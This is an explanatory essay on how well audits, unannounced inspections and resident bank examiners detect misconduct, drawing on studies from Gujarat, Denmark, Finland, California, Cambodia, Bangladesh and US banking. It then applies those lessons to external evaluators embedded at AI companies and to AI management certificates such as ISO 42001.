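Auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the audit report and share them orally or in separate emails. Several thought this pressure was greater when suppliers appointed and paid the auditing firm, but brands had applied it too. A brand that pays is further removed from the factory than the factory's owner, but it may also prefer not to have a serious violation on file. Brands still commonly make the factory pay. A 2021 academic analysis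 of a supplier to 70 brands, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that the brand required the factory to pay in nearly half of the cases.

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

An auditing company can reply to all this that it sells credibility and would soon have nothing to sell if it became known for false reports, so it should tell the truth even when a client would rather it didn't.

An auditor has a reputation with both regulators and the plants it audits. Regulators value accuracy, but the plants do the hiring, and a plant with something to hide values leniency. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) examined which reputation was more profitable for auditors in Gujarat, using the 17 audit firms for which they had backchecks at control plants. Fifteen firms reported less pollution, on average, than the backchecks found, seven of them by a statistically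 significant margin. The worst underreported by 1.5 standard deviations. The other two firms were not measurably biased in either direction.

The more accurate firms seem to have earned more, which suggests that plants did not want only leniency. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 2,800 rupees (12%) more per audit than one at the 25th, and about 9,200 more when a plant hired it as a consultant. With only 17 firms, both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no difference. The evidence is clearer that plants with more accurate auditors faced fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders or disconnected utilities. The same difference in accuracy was associated with 22% fewer of these penalties, and the association did not weaken when the researchers controlled for the pollution the Board had measured at each plant before the study.

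Duflo and colleagues conclude that cleaner plants pay for a reputable auditor to show the regulator that they have little to hide, while dirtier plants settle for cheap, lenient reports. This is plausible because the head of the Board said that it could tell good auditors from bad ones. If so, reputation mainly improves audits of cleaner plants, since the dirtier plants, which most need an accurate audit, have the most reason to avoid an accurate auditor. Across the whole market, the average report was still 0.30 standard deviations too low.

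A reputation for accuracy also depends on readers being able to tell a good audit from a bad one. The Board inspected plants itself and could compare its readings with the auditors'. Outsiders who rely on social audits usually can't make such a comparison because, as Human Rights Watch points out, the industry doesn't publish its reports, so poor audits go unnoticed. One auditing expert told the organisation that publishing the reports would force everybody to work more carefully, though the reports might also carry more disclaimers.

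According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, Gujarat's regulator extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's description of the statewide system mentions neither backchecks nor accuracy bonuses. Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, but if the regulator left out those other measures, the plant can still try to bribe the auditor it gets.

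## What do unannounced inspections find, and do they make workplaces safer?

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can report only what she sees, and factories and hospitals that know when she is coming can prepare. *Accounting for failure*, a study of regulation in England's National Health Service, quotes an informant who called this "the Queen Mother approach", in which hospitals rolled out the red carpet and sent "people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". In response, the hospital inspectorate made unannounced visits wherever it had information about a risk.

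Unannounced inspections can expose faults that a site would otherwise have hidden. They can also lead sites to fix faults before inspectors arrive, which leaves fewer to find. A fall in recorded violations after a regulator stops giving notice can therefore mean that the change achieved nothing or that it worked very well.

### Does surprise find more?

The strongest test is reported in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017). It took place in Danish public hospitals, which are periodically checked against national quality standards in a process called accreditation. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. They gave all 23 a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let them assume that the inspection would happen in the two days before the meeting. At the 12 hospitals assigned to unannounced visits, the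 inspectors arrived about three months early. A doctor and a nurse spent two days checking departments against 113 indicators.

Inspectors found only 0.6 percentage points more non-compliance at hospitals they surprised than at hospitals given notice, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points less to 2.5 points more. That rules out the five-point difference the researchers had planned for. But non-compliance at the announced hospitals was about 3.5%, so surprise could still have raised it by more than half without the trial detecting it.

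A larger problem is that Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. If they didn't prepare, inspectors saw ordinary conditions whether or not the visit was announced. The researchers could not confirm that any hospital had deliberately not prepared, but the trial is weak evidence about sites that could lose customers or be fined.

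Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, had inspectors visit Dutch nursing homes first without notice and then with notice. The unannounced visits did not reveal more or different risks, even though the homes could correct faults before the announced visits. Klerks and colleagues still concluded that unannounced visits gave better insight into the care residents received, while announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organised.

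An Australian trial suggests a similar division. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for a government health commission, describes how assessors gave 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices two days' notice instead of the usual four months or a year. Overall ratings were similar to those from each organisation's last ordinary assessment, but more organisations fell below the pass mark, largely on clinical standards. The trial did not assign organisations at random, and they may have volunteered because they were confident.

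In a study of American childcare centres covered by the same review, centres that had done well at an announced inspection did equally well at a surprise one within six months, but those that had done badly did even worse. If this pattern is common, an average over all sites understates the effect of surprise on poor performers, because it includes sites with nothing to hide, where surprise makes no difference. The effect would be hard to detect in hospitals that comply with more than 96% of their standards.

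The gap was much larger at food plants in Finland. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) compared 2,929 announced routine inspections with 828 unannounced ones at meat, fish and dairy plants. Inspectors found faults that impaired food safety or misled consumers at 6.7% of the announced visits and 16.4% of the unannounced ones, about 2.4 times as often. The gap varied with what inspectors were checking.

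| Item inspected | Faulty, announced | Faulty, unannounced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene in storage | 0.6% | 5.0% | 9.2 |
| Staff's working hygiene | 0.5% | 3.4% | 7.1 |
| Cleanliness and order of premises | 0.8% | 3.6% | 4.5 |
| Maintenance of premises | 1.6% | 4.8% | 3.1 |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | 2.4% | 5.3% | 2.2 |

The ratios come from unrounded figures. Kosola and colleagues did not test the overall difference statistically, and inspectors may have chosen unannounced visits for plants they already distrusted. Distrust probably explains some of the gap, since even the plants' own testing, which is hard to fix in a few days, looked twice as bad at unannounced visits. But it doesn't readily explain why the gap was so much wider for problems that staff can fix in an afternoon. Dairies, the group with the best results, received the top grade about equally often with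 and without notice.

Surprise also made little measurable difference in the social audits that Short and colleagues studied. Together, these studies suggest that surprise helps most with faults that a site can hide quickly and has a reason to hide, such as a doctor's habits on the ward or a dirty storeroom, but not a missing complaints procedure.

### American inspectors in Indian and Chinese drug plants

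The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long inspected American drug plants without notice while giving foreign ones weeks to prepare. It began a trial of surprise visits abroad in 2014 and paused it in 2015, according to Cooley's *FDA expands unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* (2025). Congress later ordered a new pilot in India and China, as RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections* reports. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) reports that by May 2024 the agency had carried out 114 pilot inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced).

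In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would extend unannounced inspections to more foreign plants that make food and medical products for Americans. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called the old arrangement a double standard. The agency also said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance notice of inspections. A study of more than 177,000 inspection outcomes used a broader measure and also found more problems abroad. Inspectors found objectionable conditions at 61.9% of foreign inspections and 49.3% of American ones, according to EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*.

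Both comparisons are between countries, so they can't isolate the effect of advance notice. Foreign plants may be worse, in which case announced visits were enough to show that. The study's lead author, who runs a regulatory-intelligence company, expects surprise visits to find even more problems, which is plausible but still a prediction.

India offers a partial test, because most FDA inspections there are now unannounced. News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* reports secondhand that an FDA official put the unannounced share at 87% in the latest fiscal year, up from 47% a year earlier. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) gives the inspection results for drug plants by calendar year.

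| Result of inspection | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violations | 20 (7%) | 11 (5%) |
| Lesser deficiencies | 106 (37%) | 92 (43%) |
| No objectionable conditions | 158 (56%) | 109 (51%) |
| Total | 284 | 212 |

Serious findings became rarer, while the share of visits where inspectors found some fault rose from 44% to 49%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the FDA didn't visit the same plants each year. An analyst told Rediff that the weaker plants had already dropped out.

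According to the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, an industry association, serious findings fell from 12% of inspections in India in 2015 to 8% in 2025, while the rate for the global industry rose from 9% to 13% (Business Standard, *Indian drugmakers notch cleaner USFDA inspections as global outcomes worsen*). The association's secretary general, Sudarshan Jain, said that plants now have to be ready for inspection at all times. He has an interest in saying so, but one would also expect constant readiness if surprise visits deterred violations. To separate deterrence from other causes, the FDA would have to decide at random which plants get advance notice.

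### Injuries after random inspections in California

Whether inspections reduce injuries matters more to workers than how many violations inspectors record. Regulators usually inspect workplaces where they expect trouble. Those workplaces already have more injuries, so simply comparing them with uninspected ones can make inspections look harmful.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, provided a way around this by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson matched 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection but not chosen. They measured injuries through workers' compensation claims, which are less likely than the employer's own injury log to change just because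 an inspector has told the employer to keep better records.

Injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 16%) at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 40%). The study therefore gives good evidence that inspections helped, but only a rough idea of how much. Levine and colleagues found no sign that the inspected firms cut jobs, lost sales, became less creditworthy or closed more often, though small effects of this kind could have gone undetected in a sample of this size.

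Cal/OSHA normally arrives without warning, but the matched workplaces had no random inspection, so the result shows the value of an inspection by an official who can order changes and impose fines, but not how much of that value came from surprise. The inspectors may also have helped by pointing out hazards that managers had missed.

### More inspections in Gujarat, hardly less pollution

Duflo and colleagues, the economists who reformed pollution audits in Gujarat, also tested government inspections there. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports their experiment with 960 industrial plants. For two years, they roughly doubled the inspection rate at half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants that received more visits complied only slightly more often.

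Duflo and colleagues attribute this to where the extra inspectors went. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected of being the dirtiest. By their estimate, half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be worst might get ten. The random visits found fewer of the extreme violators for whom the regulator reserved its costly penalties. In terms of the deterrence condition, the experiment doubled the chance of inspection for plants slightly over the limit, whose penalty was close to zero.

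They then used a statistical model of the regulator's behaviour to separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of choosing which plants to visit. Visits to plants the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That estimate depends on the model, which assumes that the regulator chose plants to reduce pollution. They also found that the regulator knew too little about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would lower emissions. This fits the result of their audit experiment.

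Differences between the programs and the studies could explain why the Californian and Indian results differ. Cal/OSHA chose workplaces at random only within dangerous industries, and it could fine an employer for an ordinary violation. The Californian study also compared a random inspection with none, while many plants in Gujarat were already being inspected. A manager can learn a lot from a first visit, but a third in the same year may add little unless it has consequences.

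### Naming factories in Cambodia

Publication is one such consequence. Better Factories Cambodia, which the ILO set up in 2001, monitors working conditions in the country's clothing factories through unannounced visits. The government made participation compulsory for exporters, so the worst of them could not opt out. Monitors check about 405 points of law and international standards.

Until November 2006, the programme named each factory after its second visit and published its progress in correcting violations. It then stopped naming factories but continued the visits. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang, Brown and colleagues, 2012) uses this change to study what publicity added to the effect of the visits, with data from 1,154 visits between 2001 and 2008.

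While the programme named factories, average compliance rose from 82.5% at first visits to 84.8% at second visits. Afterwards it barely changed, going from 88.3% to 88.4%. In a fuller analysis, Ang and colleagues estimated that factories were 25 percentage points more likely to start complying with a given requirement during the naming period. The improvement between visits makes sense because factories knew after the first visit that their names would appear after the second. Once naming ended, compliance slipped at factories whose main buyer had no public commitment to social responsibility, though it stayed above its original level.

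No factories were still being named after 2006, so there is no comparison group, and something else that changed at the same time may have contributed to the slowdown. Factories that joined later also started at a higher level, with fewer and perhaps harder faults left to fix, so some of the slowdown would probably have happened anyway.

The programme resumed publication in 2014, putting online every factory's record on 21 critical issues, such as emergency exits and accurate payrolls, and naming the factories with the lowest overall compliance. *Lights On* (Robertson 2019), a paper published by the programme's parent bodies, found that compliance improved on these 21 issues compared with others. That comparison would overstate the gain if managers neglected the unpublished issues to work on the published ones. But the programme's own count of violations on the 21 issues fell from 281 to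 196, so at least some of the improvement seems to have been real.

Factories on the list of worst performers deteriorated compared with the rest. Robertson suggests that many of them were struggling businesses without the resources to improve. A bad reputation can make managers want to make repairs they can't afford. Factories were also listed because they performed badly, which may account for part of the result.

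### Binding repairs in Bangladesh

The Bangladesh Accord also addressed the cost of repairs. Clothing brands and two global union federations signed it in May 2013, weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories.

Under the Accord, engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards. They published the results, and the factory received a repair plan with deadlines. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work, and had to stop buying from a factory that refused to do it. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

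By October 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and listed more than 80,000 hazards, over 70 per factory. Some buildings were so weak that the engineers called for immediate evacuation. Many of these factories had passed social audits for years. The Accord found the hazards because its engineers knew how to look for them. Surprise had little to do with it, since a factory warned of an inspection could not have strengthened a weak column overnight.

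When the first agreement ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had completed about 85% of the repairs identified in the initial inspections, many well behind schedule. By then, the unions had brought two arbitration cases against brands over repairs at their suppliers. Both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million. The repair figure is the Accord's own, and without a comparable group of factories outside the Accord, nobody can say how many lives the repairs saved. Still, a replaced fire door is stronger evidence of safety than a rising compliance score, because a second engineer can check it.

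### How inspections fail, and what inspectors have tried

An unannounced inspection loses its surprise if someone warns the site. The FDA used to coordinate its inspections in India with local authorities, which gave more people the chance to leak the date, but an official has said that it no longer does so. The agency also wants its investigators to refuse hotels and taxis arranged by the companies they inspect. A company that makes these bookings knows when the investigator is coming and has also done her a favour.

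A site can also gain time by keeping the inspector waiting at the gate. The FDA can take action against a firm that delays, denies or limits an inspection. But the manager who holds the records may be away on the day of an unannounced visit. The FDA still announces some domestic inspections so that the right people and papers will be there, though companies aren't allowed to negotiate the date.

Inspectors can take bribes, and a surprise visit may give them more opportunity because fewer people know about it. Better Factories Cambodia sends at least two monitors and rarely sends the same team to a factory twice, so managers would have to bribe at least two people they may never have met. Sending more than one monitor takes more staff time per visit, and nobody has measured how much bribery it prevents. Backchecks like those in Gujarat's audit experiment are a more direct safeguard where a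 measurement can be repeated.

The most common failure may be that no inspection takes place. The FDA completed 1,024 inspections of foreign food facilities in 2025, against a target of 19,200 set by Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *FDA Completed Just 5% of Foreign Food Inspection Target* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post investigation. The agency had carried out 28 inspections across 3,321 major berry suppliers. At that rate, even a very high fine does little to deter violations.

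One remedy is to make visits shorter. In April 2026 the FDA began a trial of one-day inspections and completed about 46 in the first month. The FDA (2026) reported that inspectors found nothing objectionable in most of them. But the trial excludes higher-risk and more complex sites, so most results would probably be clean even if one-day visits missed many problems.

Another remedy is to choose sites better, as the regulator in Gujarat tried to do. *Machine-learned epidemiology* describes FINDER, a system that predicts which restaurants are unsafe. Inspectors who followed its suggestions found 52.3% of the restaurants they visited unsafe, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections. Past results can also help regulators choose. In Finland, 16.8% of food plants with minor faults at one inspection had more serious ones at the next, compared with 5.3% of plants with a clean record. But a regulator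 that visits only suspect sites will learn little about the others, so it makes sense to keep some visits random.

Inspectors cannot see some hazards even when they arrive unannounced. In Cambodia, the unannounced visits recorded 99% to 100% compliance on sexual harassment. Many garment workers in Bangladesh reported harassment in ELEVATE's survey, so the Cambodian figures probably reflect what monitors can observe more than how supervisors behave. Interviews away from the factory can help, as Transparentem's investigations showed, and the Accord gave workers a way to complain about safety between inspections. Specialists can find technical faults that general monitors miss, but only those they are asked to look for, as the boiler explosion at Multifabs showed.

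Inspectors may also find a fault that nobody then fixes. Finnish food inspectors must return after a serious finding. When they did, 36% of faults in the maintenance of premises and 49% of faults in the plants' own sampling and testing were still there. A compulsory second visit at least shows whether the fault was fixed. The Accord went further by making the buyer responsible for repairs and giving the unions a way to enforce that responsibility.

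Even a perfect inspection covers only the time when the inspector is there, and her presence can change what she sees. Hinchcliff and colleagues cite a study of unannounced accreditation visits at 1,984 American hospitals, in which patients admitted during the week of a visit were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the weeks before or after. Staff presumably took more care once they knew inspectors were in the building, so the surprise lasted only briefly.

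The Dutch healthcare inspectorate tries to make the effect last by announcing the theme of a round of visits but not the dates. It then makes a number of unannounced visits over the following months, as *Publication of inspection frameworks* explains. An organisation can prepare only by staying ready for months, which is close to what the inspectorate wants.

Regular visits may have benefits that their written results don't capture. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, nursing-home residents were more likely to be hospitalized if their home's federal safety inspection was overdue, according to *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes*. They were not more likely to die. Among the homes that inspectors had visited, residents fared no better in those that met the safety standards than in those that didn't. Homes with overdue inspections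 may have differed in other ways, so the visits themselves may not explain the difference in hospitalizations.

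## What happens when examiners work inside the firm they examine?

The largest American banks have government examiners working permanently in their offices. These resident examiners read internal reports, question managers and follow the bank's risks from week to week. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that the company compared this with regulators stationing examiners in the biggest banks to find risks before they harm the public.

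### How resident examination works

Two federal agencies do most of this work at the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own them. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, the country's biggest bank.

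Bank supervision used to be more like a social audit. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) explains that supervisors typically examined a bank once a year and judged the quality of its loans on that date. In the early 1990s, supervisors began to look ahead because financial innovation was changing banks' risks quickly. Examiners at large banks now spend much of their time on how the bank measures and controls its risks, which takes more judgement than checking loan files.

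When examiners find a weakness, they usually first send the bank a confidential notice called a "matter requiring attention", which describes the problem and sets a timetable. The bank draws up a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank is too slow, the supervisors can issue a formal order, impose a fine, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. They also rate each bank from 1 (least concern) to 5, and a downgrade can limit what the bank may do.

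Supervisors keep the ratings confidential and generally don't disclose informal actions such as these notices, though the Federal Reserve publishes formal enforcement actions. Secrecy makes it easier for a bank to hand over damaging information, and it avoids scaring depositors away from a bank that could still fix its problems. But it prevents outsiders from judging whether the examiners are doing their job well.

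Examiners who are always present in a bank get much of the benefit that factory inspectors get from arriving unannounced. The bank can't clean up just for their visit, and it is much harder to keep a false story consistent through months of meetings and reports than through a two-day audit. But the bank's own staff still write most of what the examiners read, and no team can read everything. In terms of the deterrence condition, the certainty of inspection therefore doesn't guarantee detection.

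### Do closely supervised banks take less risk?

Like workplace inspectors, bank supervisors concentrate on the cases that worry them most, which skews simple comparisons. Hirtle and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, got around this by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. There are 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913, and each district's Reserve Bank supervises the bank holding companies based there. By 2014 the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank may therefore be among the largest in one district but not in another.

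The researchers first checked that this affected supervision. Using supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014, they found that top-ranked banks, roughly the five largest in each district, received more than twice as many hours of supervision as expected given their size, complexity, performance and ratings. They then matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

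| Measure | Top-ranked banks compared with their matches |
|---|---|
| Loans in or near default | 0.48 percentage points lower, a reduction of 25% |
| Volatility of return on assets | 40% lower |
| Ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets | No significant difference |
| Profitability | No significant difference |
| Growth in loans and assets | No significant difference |

The difference in bad loans is significant only at the 10% level, while the difference in volatility is clearer. The benefits were greatest during downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility.

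This is fairly good evidence that attention from supervisors reduces risk at little visible cost to the banks. It is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because being a big bank in a small district may bring other advantages, such as less competition, that the matching did not fully account for. The data also don't show how the supervisors reduced risk. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that they may have given the bank's own risk managers more influence in arguments with colleagues who wanted quick profits.

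The main limitation for Anthropic's comparison is that the study excludes the giant banks, because they had no similar but lower-ranked counterparts in other districts. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. The study therefore shows the value of more supervision at medium-sized and fairly large banks, but not the value of stationing a large team permanently inside JPMorgan.

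### What the examiners at JPMorgan missed

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. Other traders called one of the office's traders the London Whale because his positions were so large. The portfolio tripled to $157 billion in the first three months of that year.

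A US Senate subcommittee published the findings of its investigation in March 2013. Its chairman, Carl Levin, said the traders had ignored risk limits, hidden losses and dodged oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). John McCain, the senior Republican, accused the bank of gambling while "regulators were asleep at the switch".

The subcommittee's report supports both criticisms. JPMorgan had not told the OCC how large and risky the portfolio had become, and it left the portfolio's results out of routine reports. When the examiners asked questions, the bank gave them general assurances. But the examiners did receive reports showing that the office had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits, and they did not investigate. They also failed to notice when some monthly reports stopped arriving, and did not question a new risk model that made the portfolio look much safer.

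JPMorgan acknowledged mistakes but denied that its senior managers had meant to mislead anyone. The warnings were also easier to recognise after the losses than when they reached examiners among many other reports. Still, a missing report should be easy to spot, since a team needs only a list of which reports are due and when. Fuller access might have exposed the portfolio's results earlier, but it would not have helped with reports that the examiners already had and did not follow up.

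### Why examiners defer to banks

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to put the interests of the firms it regulates ahead of the public's. It can happen without bribes. Resident examiners at a bank see its staff every day, need their help to understand the business and may hope to work there later. An examiner who confronts the bank over one problem may find it harder to get information about the next.

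The best-known account of examiners working inside the firms they examine comes from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. Beim (2014) told the Senate that William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, invited him to study systemic risk in 2009. The report was confidential at first. According to Bloomberg News, Beim's team found that examiners in the banks' offices relied on good relations with bankers and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped them do their job. Many were reluctant to press banks to change.

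The examiners' own managers contributed to this deference. The report, as quoted by CU Times (2014), said examiners found it demoralising when a bank complained about intrusion and senior managers did not seem to support them. Some interviewees attributed the deference to examiners' lack of seniority and training. An examiner may see a problem but say nothing because she expects to lose the argument.

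CU Times presented the report as blaming the New York Fed's culture for the 2008 financial crisis, but interviews at one institution can't prove that. The interviews are more convincing about the culture itself, because the New York Fed commissioned the study and its own staff made the criticisms.

Banks can also influence supervision by switching between a national charter, which puts them under the OCC, and a state charter, which puts them under a state agency and a federal one. A 2011 study by Marcelo Rezende, which Hirtle and colleagues cite, found that banks that switched typically got a better rating from the new supervisor. This is consistent with banks looking for lenient supervisors, as polluting plants in Gujarat looked for lenient auditors, though some of the banks may have improved in the meantime.

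### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in American history. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money when they learned of the losses. Its supervisors had seen many of its weaknesses, and it had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks.

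The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of the failure put the bank's own managers and directors first among the causes. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had identified.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review and told the Senate that the staff conducting it had not supervised the bank (Barr, 2023). They were judging their own institution, which might have tempted them to be lenient, but they openly criticized it. Barr also promised to publish supervisory assessments and examination material that would normally stay secret (Reg Report, 2023). Depositors therefore had to wait until after the bank failed to read what its examiners had known.

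The Federal Reserve also blamed a 2018 reform that loosened the rules for medium-sized banks. The American Action Forum, a conservative-leaning think tank, disagreed and put more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases. Higher rates did cause the bond losses, but every American bank faced higher rates and few failed, so the increases don't excuse supervisors for leaving known problems unresolved.

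### What regulators have tried

One remedy is to rotate examiners. The OCC and the Federal Reserve limit how long a lead examiner can stay with the same large bank, usually to about five years, so that she doesn't grow too close to its managers. Her successor then depends on the bank to explain its very complicated business until she learns how it works. Short and colleagues found that social auditors recorded slightly fewer violations when they returned to a factory, which suggests that familiarity matters, though only modestly.

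Federal law also requires senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job with a bank they recently supervised. That removes the most obvious reward for leniency, but examiners can still hope for a job there later or at another bank.

A third idea is to move examiners out of the banks and have them visit as needed. They would spend less time with the people they supervise, but they would also have fewer casual conversations and see less of how decisions are made. A plan to stop banks from "seducing" regulators died under President Trump, Bloomberg News reported, so there are no results to judge. Two studies cited by Hirtle and colleagues suggest a possible drawback, because banks took more risks and became less profitable when regulators closed nearby supervisory offices. But closing an office may also reduce the amount of supervision, so these studies don't show what would happen if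 the same examiners worked the same hours from a nearby building.

Reforms after the financial crisis gave the Federal Reserve more power but did not solve the problem of examiners deferring to banks. At a 2014 hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*), a senator complained that former employees' accounts suggested the New York Fed had gone back to business as usual. One of them, Carmen Segarra, who had worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs, said that her superiors at the New York Fed pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy and then fired her. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Hockett (2014), a law professor who testified at the hearing, wrote more cautiously of "possible shortcomings" in carrying out the recommendations made after the crisis.

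### How far the comparison applies to AI companies

A bank examiner's authority comes from the law, so a bank can't send her away for asking about a sensitive subject. METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. A company that invites evaluators can decline to renew the arrangement, and it can refuse requests that the agreement doesn't cover. The evaluators may then be tempted to avoid confrontation for the same reason as the examiners Beim described, and they have less protection than those examiners did.

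Evaluators working inside an AI company also can't order it to act on their findings. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank could have escalated but were too slow to do so. An evaluator who finds a serious weakness in an AI system can try to persuade the company's managers or, if the agreement allows it, tell the public. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, whereas bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential. Publication can put pressure on a company, as it did on some Cambodian factories, but it can't force the company to stop using a model.

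Bank examiners also work with established measures. Accounting rules define a bad loan and a bank's capital, so a supervisor can compare hundreds of banks over decades, as Hirtle and colleagues did. Even so, JPMorgan made a dangerous portfolio look safer by changing its risk model. AI evaluators have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to cause serious harm, so they have to judge whether the company is measuring the right thing as well as whether its figures are accurate.

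Team size is another difference. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in industry comments collected by Global Security Mag. He welcomed the access but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and he pointed out that large banks get bigger, rotating teams with decades of established practice behind them. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

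Krell is right that six people will leave a lot unread. But a team more than ten times that size at JPMorgan did not notice when reports stopped arriving, so adding staff would not be enough. A small team can do more if it chooses a narrow question, such as whether the company investigated a particular incident properly, and pursues it by reading the records and talking to the people involved. It would then have grounds for a conclusion about that incident, but not about the rest of the company's work.

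## What do the certificates and reports of AI companies attest?

Most people who rely on an AI company will never have an evaluator inside it, so they have to judge it from certificates, security reports and descriptions of its models. These documents attest to very different things.

### A certificate for how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023 by two standards organisations. According to CEPA, a policy institute, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The certificate covers these procedures, which are together called a management system. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

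Accredited private certifiers carry out the inspections, not ISO itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit and a three-year certificate, much the same cycle as for SA8000. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers' skills, independence and procedures, according to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body.

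CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO 42001 certificates. The certificates differ in scope. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app, while IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models, as Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives a broader scope, the company's consumer and business AI products and models. It is unclear from that wording whether the scope includes models that OpenAI uses only internally.

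In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate from Schellman, an American auditing firm. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that the company had "implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. This description is fair if readers take "framework" literally. Suppose a company tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, decides that the risk is acceptable and releases it. An ISO auditor can check that the company has a procedure for such decisions, that someone was responsible and that the records are in order. The standard doesn't set the level of risk at which the company should have stopped, so two companies with very different limits could both be certified.

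The certificate is therefore almost no evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous. In the false-pass calculation, an auditor who doesn't test models for dangerous abilities detects none of the dangerous models. Well-organised companies may also build safer models, but the audit doesn't test that. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, about ten would come out during the life of one certificate.

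### Security reports

A SOC 2 report gives an independent auditor's opinion on a company's controls for security and related matters, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 2 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls worked over a period of months rather than on a single day. OpenAI's latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and addresses security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. A year of records is harder to fake than conditions in a factory on the day of an announced inspection. But only logged-in customers can read the report, so the public can't see whether the auditor found exceptions.

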